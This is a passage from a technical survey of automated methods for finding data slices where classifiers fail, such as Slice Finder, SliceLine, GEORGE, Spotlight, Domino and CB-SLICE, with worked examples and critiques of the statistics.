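Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which compares the average loss ψ on a slice S with the average loss on all the other inputs, S′. It expresses the gap as an effect size:

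$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. With two possible labels, a wrong answer given probability 0.97 has a loss of 3.5, and one given probability 0.6 has a loss of 0.9. Confident errors therefore add more to the loss than hesitant ones, which suits a search for unknown unknowns.

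Slice Finder first computes the effect size of each slice defined by a single condition. It tests those above a user-set threshold for statistical significance, starting with the largest slice. It adds the slices that pass to its results and doesn't divide them further. It then adds one more condition to each of the others and repeats the process until it has enough results.

Suppose the detector misses 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians, or 5%. It misses 300 of the 3,000 at night, 120 of the 400 in snow, and 60 of the 100 in snow at night. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the effect sizes are 0.29, 0.74 and 1.48. With a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder rejects "night" and reports "snow" without dividing it further, so the developer doesn't learn that the miss rate in snow at night is twice the rate in snow overall. Chung and colleagues chose to stop at broad slices because they are easier to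 understand and matter more to overall performance.

Slice Finder searched census records of 30,000 people for slices where a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 performs poorly. The largest weak slice was married people, with 14,065 records and an effect size of 0.58. Husbands and wives came next, so three of the top five slices described nearly the same people. The other two were 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 and 67 with exactly $4,386.

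In another test, Chung and colleagues planted weak slices by randomly flipping labels in chosen subgroups. The lattice search recovered them more accurately than a decision tree, which splits the data into separate pieces and so cannot return overlapping slices. Clustering the inputs did worse than both.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replace the stopping rule with a score that trades error against size:

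$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error overall, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the slice and α is a weight. The first bracket rewards a high error rate and the second penalizes a small slice. The whole dataset always scores zero. SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest positive scores, and by default each must contain at least 32 inputs and at least 1% of the data.

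| Slice | Pictures | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 3,000 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Snow | 400 | 30% | 3.55 | −0.80 |
| Snow and night | 100 | 60% | 5.50 | −11.00 |

The result depends heavily on α. At 0.95, "snow and night" ranks first. At 0.8, both snow slices score below zero, leaving only "night".

No slice can score above zero at α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting. A slice can't contain more errors than the whole dataset, so its relative error ē_S/ē can't exceed n/|S|, and the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. The method therefore needs α above 0.5 to return anything, and the default in their experiments is 0.95. At that default, a slice with 1% of the data needs an error rate more than 6.2 times the average to score above zero, while a slice with 10% of the data needs only about 1.5 times.

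The pruning works because adding a condition can only remove inputs, so a slice never has more inputs or more errors than any slice above it. Its error rate can be higher, though, as the snow example shows, so Sagadeeva and Boehm compute the highest score that a slice could have. Suppose the detector misses only 10 of the 2,000 large pedestrians. "Snow and large" then has at most 400 pictures and at most 10 misses. Its score can't be higher than −1.7, so SliceLine drops it and everything below it without counting any pictures. For "snow and night" the upper limit is 13.9, so SliceLine has to count the pictures. SliceLine also drops any slice whose limit is no higher than the lowest score among the K best so far.

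This works well enough for very large tables. A dataset from the advertising company Criteo had 192 million rows and 75.6 million attribute values, but only 209 values were common enough to meet the minimum size. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a small cluster. On three other datasets, which had strongly correlated attributes or thousands of common values, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the search to three or four conditions, so those results are exact only up to that depth.

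*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, takes the simplest approach to a complete search. Its tool, DivExplorer, measures every combination of attribute values that covers more than a chosen share of the data. For each one it reports the divergence, which is the subgroup's error rate minus the overall rate. The paper applies the tool to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 8.8% as high risk. Among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, that share was 30.8%. A complete search also shows which conditions reduce a problem. The rate was 15.0% for African-American men overall but 9.7% for those with no prior offences.

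### False alarms

The more subgroups a program tests, the more of them look bad by luck. Suppose the pedestrian detector is equally good on every slice, and someone tests each slice at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the 8 single conditions gives a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing all 47 conjunctions gives 91%. Both figures assume independent tests, which isn't quite right because the slices share pictures. Even without independence, 5% of the tests give false alarms on average, which is 250 for 5,000 subgroups.

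Ignoring small gaps in error rate still leaves slices that look weak by chance. If the true error rate is 5% on every slice, a slice of 100 pictures has a 2.8% chance of containing ten or more errors, so about 28 out of 1,000 such slices would seem to have at least double the average error rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 5,000 subgroups would have to pass at 0.00001. This nearly eliminates false alarms but also misses many real weaknesses. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/5,000, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results. Both need the total number of tests in advance, which Slice Finder doesn't have because the user can change the threshold and continue searching.

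Chung and colleagues use α-investing instead. The search starts with a budget of allowed error, uses some of it on each test and regains some whenever it finds a significant slice. This keeps the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries at or below the chosen level. Slice Finder risks its entire budget on every test. A failed test leaves little or nothing for later ones, so the policy depends on the real weaknesses coming early. This is one reason to test the largest slices first.

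The evidence for this correction is weak. When Chung and colleagues compare the three procedures, they describe Bonferroni as both conservative and prone to false discoveries, which is hard to reconcile. In their other experiments, including the one that produced the five census slices, they assume that every slice is significant.

SliceLine doesn't formally correct for false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that they are unlikely because slices have to be fairly large, the method returns only a few and people inspect them. The minimum size protects well on the Criteo data, where 1% is almost two million rows, but poorly on a dataset of a few thousand inputs. Returning only the top few makes the problem worse, because slices that look weak by chance tend to get the highest scores. A developer can check the returned slices by measuring them again on fresh labelled data.

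DivExplorer gives each subgroup a t-value based on the uncertainty in its error rate. The t-value doesn't account for the number of subgroups searched, so the user has to correct for that. The 30.8% subgroup has a t-value of 7.1, which would remain significant after almost any such correction. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a p-value threshold with a minimum slice size and a cap on the number of conditions, and explores the candidates with the lowest p-values first.

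### Filling in the table for photographs

Photographs rarely come with a table of attributes, and compiling one takes a lot of work (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *VISLIX*). *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates this with CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a photograph matches a phrase. The user lists the dimensions to check, such as age or clothing colour, and the possible values of each. These can come from the system's operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which it should work. CLIP tags each photograph with the best-fitting values, and SliceLine searches the resulting table for slices defined by one or two conditions. Nine yes-or-no dimensions give only 162 such slices (18 with one condition and 144 with two), so the search needs no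 pruning.

CLIP makes mistakes, and they hide weaknesses. Suppose a model fails on 50% of people in hats and 4% of people without. If only 60% of the photographs that CLIP tags "hat" really show one, the error rate on the tagged photographs is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 4% = 31.6%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate from the observed ones:

$$p(e\mid S)\approx\frac{p(e\mid C)\,p_{\neg C}-p(e\mid\neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

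S means that the person wears a hat, and C means that CLIP tagged the person as wearing one. The precision p_C is the share of "hat" tags that are right, and p_¬C is the share of "no hat" tags that are right. If p_¬C is 99%, the error rate on photographs tagged "no hat" is 4.46%, and the equation gives (0.316 × 0.99 − 0.0446 × 0.4)/0.59 = 50%, the true error rate for people who wear hats. To estimate the precisions, people check 60 photographs for each value. If the two precisions add up to about 1, the tags carry no information and the method discards the slice.

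The equation assumes that the model fails equally often on hats that CLIP detected and hats that it missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold (a dark, blurry picture, for example, could easily cause both systems to fail). Their exact formula has extra terms for this, but estimating those terms would take too much checking by hand, so they leave them out. The final ranking merges the slices found with and without the correction.

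Tests of the method used synthetic tables of 200,000 rows with known true attributes and about 30 built-in weak slices. When at least 80% of the tags were right, the search found the same slices with or without correction. When most tags were wrong, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices, while the merged search found most of them along with some false ones.

The next test used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs that people had annotated with 40 attributes. A widely used image classifier had to recognize that each picture showed a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. Its main weakness was people in hats, whom it often labelled "artifact". For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, the uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected one was 61%. The merged search's top seven slices included the six worst according to the human annotations. The correction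 can also overshoot. For beardless people in hats, it gave an error rate of 69%, while the true rate was 51%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in three pedestrian detectors, using datasets without such annotations. They left out pedestrians who appeared very small, because CLIP couldn't tag them reliably and size would have dominated the results.

| Model and dataset | Average error | Worst slice | Corrected error |
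|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k (roads) | 5.7% | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes (city streets) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

These figures are less reliable than the CelebA ones. All five of the worst BDD100k slices include "not blurry", but only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" tags and 71% of its "blurry" tags were right. The equation therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which magnifies any gap between observed error rates about fivefold. For example, observed rates of 7% and 5% would become 12.5% and 2%. For the railway slice, the published gap to the average implies a corrected error rate of about 110%, so the reported 100% seems to be a cap on an impossible number.

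The Cityscapes result is more plausible, since all five of the worst slices include dark skin and the correction only doubles the gap. But only 55% of the "dark skin" tags were correct, and if CLIP tends to give that tag to people standing in shadow, shadow might be the real cause. The test also included the dataset's training images, and the railway model had trained on data that included RailSem19, so both models may do worse on new images.

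### New combinations, never a new attribute

These methods can only return combinations of attributes that are already in the table. They can still find subgroups nobody suspected, such as snow at night or women in hats. But if the table has no column for towing, no search of it will return "on a tow truck", just as a simulation test can only cover the variables on its list.

A factor that isn't among the recorded attributes may still raise the error rate of a subgroup defined by them, but usually only slightly. If a vehicle detector missed all 40 towed cars in a slice of 3,000 night pictures, those misses would add only 1.3 points to the slice's error rate. If the increase were large enough to make the slice stand out, the method would still report only "night", though a person looking through the pictures might notice the tow trucks.

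Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that clustering methods, which need no table, could find more novel weaknesses. Yan and colleagues argue that experts can't anticipate every critical slice, and that tables of attributes miss scenes such as a car partly hidden by a tree. The problem is worse for false alarms, when the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. A list of attributes that covered these would need to include almost any object that might appear in a street, so Gannamaneni and colleagues restricted their search to missed pedestrians.

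## Clustering failures in embedding space

A search for blind spots does not need a table of attributes if it groups inputs by their embeddings. Pictures of towed cars may have similar embeddings even though no column records towing. A program can then return them as a group with a high error rate, but a person has to look at the pictures and work out what they share.

### The common steps

The developer runs labelled inputs through a neural network and records the activations of its last hidden layer, about 500 numbers per photograph for a small image classifier. Some methods compress these to as few as two numbers, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. An algorithm then looks for groups of inputs that have similar activations and that the model often gets wrong, and ranks the groups so that a person sees the worst ones first. Plumb and colleagues compare the methods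 on three points, namely which network supplies the activations, whether the method compresses them, and what shape of group it fits.

The search should use inputs that the model did not train on, because a network that has memorised its training set makes few mistakes on it.

One held-out set isn't quite enough either, because the search chooses groups using the model's errors on that set. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%, and the developer would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. Eyuboglu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, therefore find the groups on a validation set and evaluate them on a separate test set.

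### GEORGE: cluster first, then look at the errors

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method for finding subclasses that the labels don't distinguish. GEORGE takes activations from the model under test and uses UMAP to compress them to one or two dimensions while keeping neighbours together. It then clusters each true class separately, so dogs never share a cluster with cats.

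The number of clusters comes from a standard measure called the silhouette score. For each input, let a be the average distance to the rest of its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the input is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it lies on a border. GEORGE searches for the number of clusters that gives the best score. Sohoni and colleagues noticed that standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are frequently the rare subclasses that matter most. GEORGE therefore also divides the data more finely, adds any small clusters it had missed and discards the spurious ones.

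GEORGE clusters the activations without using the model's errors, then measures its performance on each cluster. This works only if the activations already separate the failing subclass from the rest. Sohoni and colleagues have a good argument that they do, at least partly. A network's prediction depends only on its last-layer activations, so if white dogs and black dogs had the same distribution of activations, the model would fail equally often on both. If it fails more often on white dogs, the two distributions must differ, and a larger gap in error rate implies a clearer separation.

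One test of GEORGE used photographs of skin lesions labelled only "benign" or "malignant". About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with patches from those without. In 70% of runs it also split the images without patches, producing one cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well its scores separate two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied lesions.

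GEORGE is an exception to the rule about training data. It fits its clusters on the training set because its second stage retrains the model to minimise the loss on the worst cluster. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to distinguish blond hair from other hair, and the original model classified only 40.3% of blond men correctly. Retraining raised that to 53.7%.

### Spotlight: search for the highest loss

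d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for errors directly. Their method moves a soft-edged sphere through the embedding space until the average loss inside it is as high as possible. An input with embedding x gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

where μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ sets how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. The method then solves

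$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ \ge\ S$$

where ℓ is the model's loss on each input. Without the minimum total weight S, the best spotlight would shrink onto the single input with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set S at 2% of the dataset for photographs and 5% for other data. A spotlight of 0.1% was too selective to show any pattern, and one of 10% took in too much.

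The optimisation starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find the next weakness, the method reduces each input's loss in proportion to the weight that input just received, ℓ′ = (1 − k/k_max)ℓ, and runs again.

d'Eon and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts whether people would perceive a face as male or female. The five spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. GEORGE's clusters on the same model mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions, and their members had little in common beyond the label. Spotlight can also cross class boundaries. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, it returned groups such as "people at work" and "tools", where the classifier confused several related classes with each other. GEORGE can only divide existing classes, and with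 50 validation images per class its clustering failed altogether.

The authors made these judgements by looking at pictures, and the results were less clear elsewhere. On chest X-rays they found groups with high contrast or a letter "R" at the side, but they could have spotted those by sorting the images by loss. They add that they are not radiologists and may have missed the real pattern in other groups.

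### Domino and PlaneSpot: mixture models that include the predictions

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. *Domino* extends it so that each cloud also has its own distribution of true labels and of predicted labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues choose the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

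Here z is the embedding of input i, y its true label, ŷ the model's label, and S_j its membership in slice j. The weight γ balances closeness in the embedding against agreement on the type of error.

Suppose the model calls a white dog a cat, and the dog's embedding lies exactly between two slices of equal size and spread. Slice A is 90% dogs, slice B is 90% cats, and the model calls 90% of each slice "cat". The embedding and the prediction fit both slices equally well, so only the true label affects which slice is more likely. With γ = 1, slice A is 9 times as likely as B. With γ = 3, it is 9³ = 729 times as likely, and the dog would be assigned to A even if its embedding were considerably closer to B.

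When γ, the weight Domino gives to labels and predictions, is very high, the embedding hardly matters and the slices become the cells of the confusion matrix, such as "dogs labelled cat". Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this grouping as a baseline. It beat Domino's mixture on blind spots caused by a misleading correlation, but Domino did much better on rare and mislabelled subgroups. The baseline's success on correlations makes sense, because if a model identifies dogs by a dark coat, nearly every dog it calls a cat will lack one. Domino's embeddings also cover text, so it can attach a phrase to each slice.

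PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, handles one class at a time, as GEORGE does. It compresses the tested model's activations to two dimensions with scvis, a tool built for identifying types of cell in biology, and scales both to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the true class multiplied by a weight w. An ordinary Gaussian mixture clusters these triples, and the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters, sets the number of clusters. PlaneSpot ranks them by

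$$\text{error rate}\times\text{number of errors}$$

A cluster with 4 errors in 4 inputs scores 4, one with 10 errors in 20 scores 5, and one with 30 errors in 300 scores 3.

### Twelve dogs

Suppose the pet classifier's owner has 12 held-out photographs of dogs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace each photograph's embedding with a single number.

| Dogs | Position | Probability given to "dog" | Errors | Log loss of each |
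|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 black | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 grey | 4.75 to 5.25, in steps of 0.1 | 0.45 for the first five, 0.55 for the last | 5 | 0.80 for the first five, 0.60 for the last |
| 3 white | 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 | 0.03 | 3 | 3.51 |

The positions and the confidences both separate the colours, so suppose PlaneSpot's mixture returns three clusters, one for each colour. PlaneSpot scores each cluster by multiplying its error rate by its number of errors. The grey dogs score 5/6 × 5 ≈ 4.2, the white dogs 1 × 3 = 3 and the black dogs 0, so PlaneSpot ranks the grey dogs first.

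Suppose Spotlight requires a total weight of at least 2.5. A spotlight centred at 9.0 with τ = 1 gives the white dogs weights of 0.99, 1 and 0.99, for a total of 2.98, and has an average loss of 3.51. No position gives a higher average, since no photograph has a higher loss. The same spotlight centred on the grey dogs has an average loss of 0.77. Spotlight therefore returns the white dogs. It then reduces their losses to almost zero, so the next spotlight moves to the grey dogs.

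The white dogs are the unknown unknowns, although fixing the errors on grey dogs would remove more mistakes. The grey dogs' scores are near 0.5, so active learning would have sent them to a person anyway.

### How much a confident mistake counts

Spotlight selected the white dogs because of the logarithmic loss, which Slice Finder also uses. With two labels, if a model gives the wrong label a score of s, the loss is −ln(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

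| Score of the wrong label | Log loss | Equivalent number of errors at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 5.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 8.7 |

Methods that maximise this loss favour confident errors without needing a threshold, whereas counting errors would give every row the same weight. Spotlight is one such method, and so is the manifold-compactness method below when its loss is logarithmic.

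The published formula for Domino includes the predicted label but not its score, so an error at 0.55 counts the same as one at 0.99. Yu and colleagues describe Domino as taking probabilities as input, and a version that did would be somewhat more sensitive to confidence. PlaneSpot uses confidence to separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones, but its ranking counts them equally. GEORGE uses errors only after clustering. None of these methods is limited to finding unknown unknowns, though a developer could discard low-confidence errors before clustering or inspect only clusters with high confidence scores.

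The drawback of favouring confident errors is that the most confident ones are often mistakes in the test labels. On a set of Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues found that the inputs with the highest loss were almost entirely reviews whose star rating contradicted their text. One called a CD a waste of money but gave it four or five stars. The spotlight's minimum total weight helped it avoid these mistakes, because they are scattered across the embedding. The first spotlight instead found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English.

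### Manifold compactness

Spotlight's groups are spheres, and a set of similar inputs need not be round. High-dimensional data tend to lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Yu and colleagues approximate the surface with a graph in which each input has links to its ten nearest neighbours. Let q_ij be 1 if input j is one of the ten neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice S is

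$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij}$$

This score is the average number of a member's ten neighbours that are also in the slice, so the maximum is 10. A random slice containing 5% of the data would score about 0.5.

They compared this measure with the variance of the embeddings on groups whose members already had human labels. Blond men should form a more coherent group than blond people in general, and their compactness was higher. But their variance was also higher, 39.6 against 36.2, which would wrongly suggest a looser group.

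The search gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness. The slice is the αn inputs with the highest weights. Removing it and repeating the search gives the next slice. The developer tries several values of λ on half of the validation data. Yu and colleagues keep the value that gives the most compact slice on the other half, as long as accuracy there is at least 15 points below average.

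Adding another input never lowers this objective, so the slice always reaches its size limit. In the example with 12 dogs, using two nearest neighbours per dog and λ = 1, the method returns the white dogs when the limit is three photographs, but mixes them with three of the grey dogs when the limit is six. Yu and colleagues set α at 5% for validation sets under 5,000 inputs and 1% for larger ones, and leave a better way of choosing it to future work.

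Yu and colleagues tested their method on 886 models from the benchmark that accompanies Domino, each with a known weak slice. They measured precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the known one. The new method scored 47% against Domino's 36% on slices with a misleading correlation, 61% against 53% on rare subgroups, and 61% against 52% on mislabelled ones. Domino was the next best method, and PlaneSpot came last each time. PlaneSpot may have been at a disadvantage because Plumb and colleagues designed it for the tested model's own activations, while the main experiments used embeddings from an outside model. The new method also had the highest compactness, but compactness is part of what it maximises.

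They also ran the method on models with no planted slice. The table gives accuracy, except for the driving scenes, where it gives average precision, a standard score for object detectors.

| Data and class | Whole class | New method's slice | Spotlight's slice | What the new method's slice seems to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 76.4% | 33.8% | 26.3% | Men |
| CelebA, other hair | 98.2% | 75.7% | 65.9% | Women in a vintage style |
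| Chest X-rays, ill | 45.5% | 31.5% | 19.5% | Frontal view |
| Chest X-rays, healthy | 91.0% | 63.3% | 64.9% | Left side view |
| Online comments, toxic | 61.2% | 25.2% | 48.6% | Support for minority groups |
| Driving scenes, pedestrians | 71.4% | 53.8% | 57.3% | Night |
| Driving scenes, traffic lights | 69.2% | 57.3% | 46.3% | Night |

In four of the seven cases, Spotlight found a slice on which the model performed worse, but the authors still prefer the new method in those cases because its slices are easier to interpret. The last column is based on samples of images that the authors inspected. For the comments, they asked ChatGPT how the slice differed from other toxic comments and then checked its answer.

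A shared property isn't necessarily the cause of the errors. If frontal X-rays are the most common kind, a slice of them may do little to explain why the model fails. Yu and colleagues partly tested this by adding training images with the properties they had found. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing labelled group in CelebA from 37.8% to 59.8%, while the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%. On the X-rays it rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% with random images. The search for more coherent slices was slower, taking 39 seconds on 3,056 photographs while Domino took 1.3.

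### Whose embedding?

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot use activations from the model under test. Domino and the manifold-compactness method use embeddings from an outside network, usually CLIP, a vision-language model. The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of clustering algorithm.

Suppose the pet classifier has learned to use only coat colour. Its activations then place white dogs among white cats, because it treats them alike. If a region holds 40 white dogs that it gets wrong (a loss of 3.51 each) and 160 white cats that it gets right (0.03 each), the average loss there is about 0.73. A region of grey animals where half the predictions are low-confidence errors has about the same average loss, so the white dogs would barely stand out to Spotlight. d'Eon and colleagues warn of this problem using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of water birds appear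 against water and 95% of land birds against land. A model can score well in training by relying on the background, and its activations then carry little information about the bird.

Sohoni and colleagues' argument still holds, but only within a class. Among the dogs alone, coat colour separates the white ones from the rest, so GEORGE can find them. The label in Domino's formula has a similar effect.

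Clustering within a class does not separate two problems that the model represents similarly. A brown dog in a cat costume and a white dog may both have activations close to those of cats. The developer would get one cluster with two causes, and might fix only one of them.

An embedding from another model may separate examples that the classifier's own activations group together. In the CelebA test, the GEORGE cluster that best matched blond men was only 14% blond men, compared with their 6% share of all blond people. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's activations with embeddings from BiT, a large network pretrained on images alone, the share rose to 93%. Retraining on the new clusters gave 87.3% accuracy on the worst group, close to the 89.3% they got with the true group labels.

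But BiT gave worse results than the model's own activations on their other three datasets, which included handwritten digits and skin lesions. An outside network can separate inputs only by features it has learned to represent, so it may place two images close together even if they differ in a detail that matters a great deal to the tested model. CLIP was trained on images and captions from the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues note that such embeddings may carry society's biases. They ask whether this makes a search less likely to find failures on underrepresented groups.

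The Domino paper compared embeddings while keeping the clustering method fixed. On photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well with trained models, and both beat the tested model's activations by nearly 15 points in precision at 10. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations, since a model that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain in its activations. For medical images and brain recordings, the paper used embeddings trained on the data together with doctors' reports. With simulated predictions, precision on chest X-rays was 0.77 with one of these embeddings and 0.70 with BiT.

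So a reasonable first choice is the model's own activations for finding a shortcut, and an outside embedding, if a suitable one exists for the data, for finding a rare subgroup. Since a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of failure to expect, running both seems sensible. A company that rents a model through an online service sees only its predictions, so it has to use an outside embedding.

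### CB-SLICE: cluster by named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding in which each number represents a named concept. It works only on concept-bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts that people can understand and then compute the label from those predictions alone. A bird classifier might predict "medium size", "webbed feet" and "lake in background", then derive "water bird" from them. If such a model returns a wrong label, either it got a concept wrong or it combined correct concepts badly.

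CB-SLICE discards every correct prediction in the validation set and asks which concepts could have changed the wrong ones. If the model gives concept i the probability ĉ, the score of that concept is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}\!\left(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\right)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}\!\left(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\right)$$

where ŷ is the model's distribution over labels, the subscripts mean that someone has set the concept to absent (0) or present (1), and D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another. CB-SLICE averages the score over the errors in each class and keeps the top few concepts.

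This filter may make unknown unknowns harder to find. Suppose the probability of "water bird" is 0.8 if "medium size" is certainly present, 0.3 if it is certainly absent, and varies linearly in between. If the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.13. If the model gives it 0.99, the score is about 0.006, because the formula gives almost no weight to the possibility that the model is wrong about the concept. A concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence may therefore be removed before the clustering starts.

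The method then fits a Gaussian mixture to the logits of the remaining concepts. A logit is ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)), which stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1. The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{GMM}+\lambda\left(\mathcal L_{true}+\mathcal L_{pred}\right)$$

The first term measures how well the mixture fits. The other two are low when membership of a slice predicts which concepts are really present and which ones the model thinks are present, so members of a slice tend to share the same mistakes. To rank the slices, Konforti and colleagues combine two measures, how consistently the members get the same wrong label (MC) and how closely they point in the same direction from the origin of the logit space (SC):

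$$SI=\left(1-e^{-N/\tau}\right)\cdot\tfrac12\left(MC+\tfrac{1+SC}{2}\right)$$

N is the size of the slice, and the first factor pushes very small slices down the list. (Here τ only sets how small is too small.)

They tested it on four datasets, each with two known error slices. In MetaShift, for example, most training pictures of cats were taken indoors and most pictures of dogs outdoors, so the slices were outdoor cats and indoor dogs. MNIST-Sum asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. These are the precisions at 10 for a concept-bottleneck model that learned its concepts first and its labels second:

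| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Part of this lead probably comes from discarding the correct predictions. Errors are concentrated in the known slices by construction, so even a random handful of errors would include many examples from those slices. Konforti and colleagues suggest that working only with errors explains the advantage. The comparison would be more informative if the other methods had also started from errors alone, or if the table included a random sample of errors as a baseline.

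The named concepts make the results easier to act on. In one Waterbirds slice, the model misclassified land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that annotation in the data were water birds. The background alone did not explain the failure, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In MNIST-Sum, the method found a slice that nobody had planted, in which the model misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2. In another slice, the model predicted every concept correctly but still got the sum wrong, because pairs of 1s that weren't coloured red were rare in training. More varied 3s in the training data could fix the first problem, and more of these pairs could fix the second.

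An ordinary network has no concept layer, so CB-SLICE can't search it. A developer could train a concept-bottleneck model on the same data, but the slices would then describe the new model's errors, which may differ from the original's. The method also needs a complete and accurate list of concepts. In these tests, the lists included the background of the bird pictures and the colour red, the same properties that defined the known slices. If towing is not on the list, the method could still group towed cars by other concepts the model got wrong, but "towed" could not be among the slice's keywords.

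## Putting a cluster of failures into words

If a clustering method puts the towed cars in one group, the developer has perhaps twenty pictures and an error rate. To add the failure to a scenario parameterization or ask a test fleet to film more examples, the developer also needs a description in words, such as "the detector misses cars on tow trucks".

The statement also has to be true. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a company whose detector seems to miss stop signs in snow. If it does, the company can film more snowy roads or delay its launch in snowy regions. If the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere, the company wastes that effort, and retraining on the extra snowy footage might make the detector worse on other groups of images.

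### The selection effect

The zebra example from Plumb and colleagues also shows how a description can fit every picture in a folder and still be wrong about the model. If a test set has 1,000 pictures of zebras, 400 of them with people, and the model is right on 90% of both kinds, it gets 40 pictures with people wrong and 60 without.

If a clustering method returns 20 of those 40, "zebras with people" describes every picture in the cluster, even though having people in the picture doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The cluster is misleading because the method chose the pictures partly for their errors. Twenty pictures of zebras with people drawn at random would include two errors on average.

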